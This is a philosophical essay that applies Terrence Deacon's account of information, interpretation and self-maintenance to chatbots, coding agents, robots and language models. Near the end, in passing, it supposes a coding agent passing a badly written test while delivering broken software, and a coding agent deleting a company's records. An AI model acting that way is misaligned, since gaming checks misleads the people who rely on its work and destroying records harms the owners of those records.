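Dickins (2021), in *Data and context*, asks who the autogen's sign is produced for. In his view, a broken shell sets off chemistry much as a finger flips a switch. He defines information as data plus context, where the context is a system already prepared to respond to the data. For example, a DNA triplet informs a cell only because the cell has machinery for building proteins. Dickins says that evolutionary biologists, including Richard Dawkins, have always assumed such a context. Deacon accuses Dawkins of reducing information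 to copying, and his reply to Dickins deals mainly with copying. He insists that many biologists treat copying as enough for information, and cites the biologist David Haig's statement that RNA molecules can store information. Deacon says they can do so only inside a cell or an artificial substitute for one.

Deacon holds that a sign is for the system whose existence is at stake. He describes the broken shell as a sign that the autogen may cease to exist, and the repair as the interpretation of that sign. This is unconvincing for the basic autogen, because the break is the damage itself and the chemistry responds to nothing beyond it. The version with the sensitive shell is a better candidate, because the molecules stuck to its surface do it no good there but indicate what lies outside. Dickins could still call this a switch, but his definition, unlike Deacon's, does not require the system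 to gain or lose anything by responding. They therefore disagree about more than vocabulary, since some systems would process information on Dickins's definition but not on Deacon's.

Fodor doubted that an interpreter was needed. In his 2012 review of *Incomplete Nature*, he agreed with Deacon that computations in themselves are not about anything, but suggested that what they lack is the right causal connection to the world. A computer cannot think about the weather, he wrote, but perhaps a robot could if the computer were properly built into it and the robot were properly placed in the world. Deacon also requires a causal connection, or at least the possibility of one. He adds an interpreter because, he argues, causes alone do not settle which of its many causes a signal is about, or when a response to it is a mistake. To do without an interpreter, Fodor would have to define "properly"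 in a way that settles both questions.

Fodor also rejected the idea that wholes have powers their parts lack. He wrote that an army can overrun a country though no single soldier can, but the army is just the soldiers taken together. Deacon claims that the autogen's main properties are not reducible to the chemistry of its components, but he hardly needs that claim. By his own account the autogen runs on ordinary chemistry, and its repairs can succeed or fail even if the molecules and their arrangement fully explain them.

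### Measuring significance by work saved

In the abstract of *Information and Reference*, Deacon suggests a way to measure significance, the usefulness of information to some system. The measure is how much work the information saves the system in reaching "a preferred target condition".

An invented example shows how this differs from counting bits. An animal knows that food is at one of two equally likely sites, and visiting either site uses 10 kilojoules (kJ) of energy. Without a signal, the animal is equally likely to need one visit or two, so it uses 15 kJ on average. A signal that identifies the site carries 1 bit.

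| What the animal has to go on | Cost at 10 kJ a visit | Cost at 100 kJ a visit |
|---|---|---|
| No signal (average) | 15 kJ | 150 kJ |
| True signal | 10 kJ | 100 kJ |
| False signal | 20 kJ | 200 kJ |

A true signal saves the animal 5 kJ when the sites are close and 50 kJ when they are far apart, though it carries one bit in both cases. A false signal makes the animal use as much extra energy as a true one would have saved.

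If the signal is right nine times out of ten, the animal uses 11 kJ on average. It saves 4 of the possible 5 kJ, although the signal carries only about 0.53 bits. A signal that is always wrong again carries a full bit by Shannon's measure, because an animal that had learned to go to the other site would never miss. But an animal that trusts the signal loses 5 kJ every time. The signal is the same for both animals, so its significance depends on how each one interprets it.

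The word "preferred" could make the account circular, an objection Fodor raised against *Incomplete Nature* more generally. A preference is already about something, so it cannot help explain how anything comes to be about anything. Deacon can answer by pointing to the autogen, whose work tends to restore its own intact organization without needing thoughts. Human purposes are harder to explain this way, since people often use information for ends that do nothing to keep them alive.

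The work that useful information saves also can't always be calculated. If a rabbit hears a warning and escapes a fox, we would have to compare the work it did with the work it would have needed to survive without the warning, and perhaps no amount would have been enough. In 2018, Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a measure that handles such cases better. It measures how much worse a system would do at keeping itself in a low-entropy state, such as being alive, if someone scrambled the correlations between the system and its surroundings. Information that makes no difference to this has no value on their measure, and misleading information can have negative value.

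The two measures can disagree. If the foraging animal has only enough energy for one visit, a true signal raises its chance of survival from one half to certainty. If it has a week's reserves, it will survive the day with or without the signal. The signal saves 5 kJ on average in both cases. Over a whole winter, though, many such savings could decide whether the animal lives, so the signal's value on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure depends on how far ahead one looks.

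## Applying the tests to AI systems

Deacon's measure of significance applies only to systems for which some outcomes are better than others, and he does not think computers are among them. In 2007, well before the current language models existed, he wrote that machines and linguistic signs get their functions through "a kind of parasitism on human purposiveness". A pump's function is to move water because somebody wants the water moved, whereas a heart's pumping helps keep the heart itself alive.

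In 2008 Deacon gave the name "misplaced aboutness" to the mistake of locating a message's content in whatever carries it. He thought it was everywhere in computational theories of mind and language. His examples of carriers include a computer algorithm, a DNA molecule and a neural circuit. If there is no content in a neural circuit either, then finding none in a program does not show that programs differ from brains. Deacon has to find the difference in the larger process that the program or circuit belongs to.

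### What Deacon says about current AI

At a New York University symposium in March 2023, Deacon argued that computing and thinking differ physically and in how they involve signs. In the abstract of his talk, included in the NYU Center for the Humanities' *Signs of Artificial Life*, he criticizes a loose use of "information" that reduces its three meanings to properties of signals.

He was blunter in a 2025 interview on the Hunger for Wholeness podcast, *How Abstractions Impact Ecological Crisis with Terrence Deacon (Part 1)*, where he called "artificial intelligence" a terrible name for what is really "the simulation of intelligence". He said that a simulation of the solar system can reproduce the planets' orbits but contains no gravity, mass or velocity. Likewise, he sees no mind, value, truth or falsity in AI except what people impose on it.

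Comparing simulated intelligence to a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet, does not show much by itself, because a simulated pocket calculator still produces real sums. Deacon needs a reason to think that intelligence is more like the storm than like the sums. His theory provides one, because it treats interpretation as physical work that helps to keep a system going, which simulated work does not do. Anyone who rejects that view of interpretation has little reason to accept the comparison.

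In the second part, *How to "Fall Up" into a Collective Future with Terrence Deacon*, Deacon compared people fascinated by AI to Narcissus, who died staring at his own reflection. But he also called AI a useful tool, as mirrors are. He thinks Socrates was right to worry that writing would weaken people's memories, but people now know what Socrates thought only because of writing. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now draw on most of what people have written in English. Deacon expects people who rely on them to lose some abilities and gain others.

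Deacon gives a harsher description in another podcast interview, The Trajectory's *AI Is a “Deep Fake of Intelligence”* (2026). According to the show notes, he regards language models as statistical models built from human text, which can simulate language convincingly without wanting, knowing or caring about what is true.

His most developed proposal, in *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics* (Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon, 2025), is more generous. It compares a language model to DNA, since both store useful patterns in compressed form, outside the activity that produced them. The patterns in a model are "fossils" of human expression, which become meaningful only when people interpret them again. People can then write something new, which may be used to train later models. Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon think language models are valuable for helping people reflect on themselves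 and try out hypotheses at little risk.

This fits Deacon's view that DNA took over storing information in a system that could already interpret it. In the comparison, human culture plays the role of the cell. But DNA makes nothing without a cell, while a computer can turn a stored model into pages of new text before anybody reads them, so some of the unpacking happens outside human culture. Deacon can reply that the text matters to nobody until a person reads it, but that reply rests on his theory of interpretation, not on the comparison with DNA.

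### The argument in steps

Deacon has not set out his case against meaning in AI as a formal argument. It can be reconstructed as follows:

1. A signal is information in the full sense only for a system that interprets it.
2. To interpret a signal, a system must use it to direct work that helps to maintain the system itself.
3. Present AI systems do not maintain themselves. People build them, power them and repair them.
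4. Present AI systems therefore interpret nothing, and any meaning in their outputs is meaning for people.

Deacon asserts the first two steps in his work on biology, and in interviews he comes close to stating the conclusion. The third step is this report's inference from his views, although a recent paper supplies part of it for one kind of AI.

That paper, by Hamidi and Deacon, concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to increase a numerical reward. An engineer usually decides what earns the reward. The program's normativity is therefore "borrowed, not generated". Some researchers add a reward for curiosity so that the program explores without further instruction, but Hamidi and Deacon reply that this only replaces one human-designed objective with another.

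Hamidi and Deacon find the same difficulty in explanations of animal motivation. An animal may find food rewarding because its blood sugar has fallen below a certain level. Biologists appeal to evolution to explain why that level is the right one. But evolution requires something that already survives and reproduces, so they conclude that the chain of explanation has to end in a system that keeps itself in existence and can reproduce. They offer the autogen as a model of such a system.

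They also argue that a reward cannot express some biological goals. Suppose an animal must keep its risk of death to 5 percent or less. A dangerous site yields 10 units of food at a risk of 10 percent, and a safe one yields 2 units at no risk. The animal does best to choose the dangerous site half the time, which gives it 6 units on average at a risk of 5 percent. No pair of scores for the two sites can make this mixture the single best choice, because an average of two scores is never above the higher one. This is a limit on rewards, but engineers can program a machine to respect a limit on risk, so this argument distinguishes organisms from machines less well than the argument about where goals come from.

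Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, examined how language models work and the extensions that make them more like agents. They too concluded that a language model does not qualify as an agent.

### Four machines

Deacon's three tests concern what a signal can carry, what it can be about and to whom it matters. A chatbot easily passes the first two. It writes by choosing one short piece of text after another, and if it had 100,000 equally likely pieces to choose from, each choice would carry about 16.6 bits. Real text is more predictable, so the actual figure is lower. The chatbot's output can be about anything that would have changed that output. For example, if it repeats a misprint found in only one edition of a book, a reader can infer that its training text included that edition or something copied from it.

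The third test is harder. If a chatbot gives a sailor the wrong forecast, the sailor may drown, but the chatbot runs as before. A continuing flow of electricity keeps its chips far from equilibrium, but technicians and power companies maintain that flow. The company may withdraw a chatbot that gives bad answers, so the answers can affect how long it runs. A farmer may likewise get rid of a cow that gives little milk. But unlike the chatbot, the cow also keeps itself alive by digesting its food and healing its wounds, regardless of how much milk it gives.

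A coding agent, a program that writes and changes software, can also detect its own mistakes. It edits a program, runs the tests, sees which ones fail and tries again. Deacon describes this kind of check when he says people can test a message by acting on it. Footnotes2Plato's *Goals Go All the Way Down* (2025) describes a dialogue in which the biologist Michael Levin told Deacon that any system capable of error already has norms. Deacon asked who the beneficiary was. For the coding agent, it is normally the person who wanted the software. If that person wrote a bad test, the agent can pass it and deliver software that doesn't work, without being harmed itself.

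An agent that repairs the software it runs on is a less clear case. Its repairs would maintain part of the organization that makes them, since a bad edit could stop the agent from working, but people would still maintain the computer. Deacon's definition of a self does not specify how much of its own organization a system has to maintain.

Suppose a robot has to find a working charger at one of two places, and each trip uses 10 kilojoules. A true signal saves it 5 kilojoules on average, the same amount a similar signal saved the foraging animal. By Deacon's measure, the signal is significant to the robot if reaching the charger counts as the robot's own preference. Hamidi and Deacon would probably say it doesn't. They criticize a mathematical model of an autonomous agent because its designers supplied both the "charger" and the arrangement that made the agent's use of energy productive. The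 robot also renews only its energy and can't replace a worn motor. If its battery runs out, somebody can recharge it a month later and it will carry on, whereas nothing revives an autogen whose contents have dispersed.

The last case is an imaginary machine that mines its own metal, makes its own motors and chips, and replaces each part before it fails. Its work would maintain the organization that does the work, so it would meet Deacon's definition of a self. Its human origin should not disqualify it, because Deacon denies that a thing's history determines what its parts now do. Hamidi and Deacon say that the principle behind the autogen does not depend on a particular material and that people might engineer it. However, they define their target as self-persistence "through replication", so they might also require the machine to copy itself.

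| System | What a mistake can cost the system | Who maintains its organization | Is it a self in Deacon's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Nothing directly | People | No |
| Coding agent | Usually nothing beyond another attempt | People | No, though self-repair complicates this |
| Recharging robot | Its charge | People, except for the charge | Probably not |
| Self-rebuilding machine | Its existence | The machine | Probably |

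The answers in the last column apply Deacon's definition to cases he has not discussed in detail. Deacon's case depends on self-maintenance. Energy use cannot explain the answers, because all four machines use energy, and neither can error correction, because the coding agent corrects errors well.

### Words that belong to a community

People who have never seen a platypus can use the word "platypus" to refer to the animal because their community uses it that way. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) defends two versions of the idea that language models may be able to do the same. One requires a speaker to draw on a stored record of how a community uses a name, which the paper says language models plausibly do. The other comes from Ruth Millikan, who treats words as social conventions that survive because they serve a function. On this view, a word's meaning doesn't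 have to come from the speaker's state of mind.

Deacon can accept much of this objection. In 2007 he grouped linguistic signs with machines because both depend on people. A printed dictionary is full of words that refer to things, but it is not a speaker. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) takes a similar position. It describes a language model as automating one phase of written communication, the production of fluent and suitable text, which still needs interpretation and use to complete its meaning. The objection is a good reason to think that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary English meanings, but it does not show that they mean anything to the chatbot.

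The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argued in 2025 that the sentences language models produce have no literal meaning. In their view, literal meaning requires certain intentions, which the models cannot plausibly have, and deferring to a community of speakers is no substitute. They accept that readers can still learn true things from the output.

This is a stronger claim than Deacon's, and harder to believe. When a station's computer displays "The 9:15 is late", the sentence seems to mean that the 9:15 is late, though the computer intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the people who programmed the display had the required intentions. That reply is harder to make for a chatbot, since nobody planned its particular sentences. But the reader uses the same knowledge of English in both cases, and Deacon's account can explain the meaning by the reader's interpretation,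 without assuming that the machine has intentions.

### Structure and selection inside models

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that language models form internal representations of what words are about, in addition to learning statistics about which words tend to go together. Some of the evidence comes from experiments with board games. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the game Othello, without showing it a board. They found that its internal states tracked the position of the pieces, and that changing those states changed the moves it predicted.

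Deacon would probably call it misplaced aboutness to locate the meaning in these internal states. That is a fair warning, but by his own list it also applies to a neural circuit that tracks a rat's position in a maze. The Othello states meet his conditions for reference, because a different game would have produced different states. They also affect what the model does. Deacon can still deny that the game matters to the model, but given the experiments, it is misleading to say that such a model merely reflects the surface of language.

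The states can also be wrong about the board, and training tends to remove errors that lead to bad predictions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes training as artificial selection, which could give a model's parts functions of the kind Millikan derives from natural selection. *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* (van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026) goes further and describes training as greatly accelerated evolution in an environment of pure text.

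The comparison with evolution is loose. Training usually adjusts one set of numbers step by step to reduce a measured error, whereas natural selection works on many variants that already exist. Hamidi and Deacon mention that some researchers distinguish between these two kinds of learning. But Millikan's theory may require only that a structure exists because of what it did in the past, and training can meet that condition.

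Deacon rejects Millikan's theory, as the case of the trees showed, though lucky mistakes suggested that his own account also needs to appeal to some history. His most defensible position is that training can give a model's internal states a reliable function, but that this function serves people, not the model.

### A claim to have built a self in software

ter Horst and Zambrano (2026), in *Teleodynamic Learning*, say that they have put Deacon's self-maintaining dynamics into a computer program. ("Teleodynamic" is Deacon's word for systems that act toward ends by maintaining themselves.) Their program sorts examples into categories using a changing set of hypotheses. It also keeps a running total that they call energy. Correct predictions add to the total, and changes to the set of hypotheses use it up. The program removes hypotheses that predict badly, and it stops adding new ones when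 further changes no longer seem worth their cost. ter Horst and Zambrano identify the set of hypotheses as the beneficiary, and insist that this is "not merely an analogy to evolution".

In tests on small standard datasets, the program correctly classified 93.3 percent of test examples from a well-known collection of iris flowers, compared with 91.1 percent for logistic regression, a common statistical method. This shows that the program can learn, but not whether it has anything to lose.

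The "energy" is a number in the computer's memory. If it falls to zero, the program can no longer make certain changes, but the electricity keeps flowing. The designers also wrote the rule that weighs prediction errors against complexity and energy. Deacon's remark about simulated planets applies here, because the program represents an energy shortage without being short of energy. Hamidi and Deacon say that self-maintenance could occur in other materials, but they mean real physical processes that would run down if they did not sustain each other.

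### Having a stake and having a meaning

Perhaps Deacon has explained what it is to have a stake in something, but not what it is to mean something. Suppose engineers install the same chatbot in an ordinary computer and in the self-rebuilding machine, and both copies write the same accurate paragraph about the French Revolution. The self-rebuilding machine has a stake in its own survival, but the paragraph doesn't help it repair itself. It is hard to see why the paragraph would mean more to that machine than to the ordinary computer.

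Deacon can reply that his second step requires a system to use the signal to direct its own work. By that standard, a reading from a worn bearing means something to the self-rebuilding machine, but the paragraph does not. This reply is consistent, but people understand many paragraphs that do nothing to keep them alive. Deacon grants that biological function does not explain what words represent, but in 2008 he called it "the functional ground out of which all semiosis [the use of signs] must emerge".

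The claim that a system must maintain itself to understand language needs an argument. Human language arose among living things that maintain themselves, but this does not show that self-maintenance is necessary for understanding it. Deacon's best argument is that unless a system has something at stake, nothing settles which of a signal's many causes the signal is about, or when a response to it is a mistake. A stake helps settle this when the signal is about a bearing or a food source. When the subject is the French Revolution, reference and error depend mostly on the conventions of language and the historical evidence, and a machine can be sensitive to both.

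### What the denial does not imply

Deacon's interviews and papers on AI set no limit on how well a machine can perform. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, on November 20, 2026, and that he found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The next day, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result neither supports nor refutes Deacon's account, because a proof is valid whether or not it matters to the system that produced it. It would count against the argument that AI could not solve such problems because it lacks understanding.

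Jaeger (2023), starting from similar premises, contrasted living things with algorithms and urged people to concentrate on current narrow AI, not on "the extremely unlikely prospect of the emergence of true agency in artificial systems". Hamidi and Deacon are more open to that prospect because they think people might engineer the kind of process that makes an agent.

AI can cause harm even if the denial is correct. A coding agent can delete a company's records while following a badly written instruction, and the loss is the same whether or not the agent has a stake in anything.
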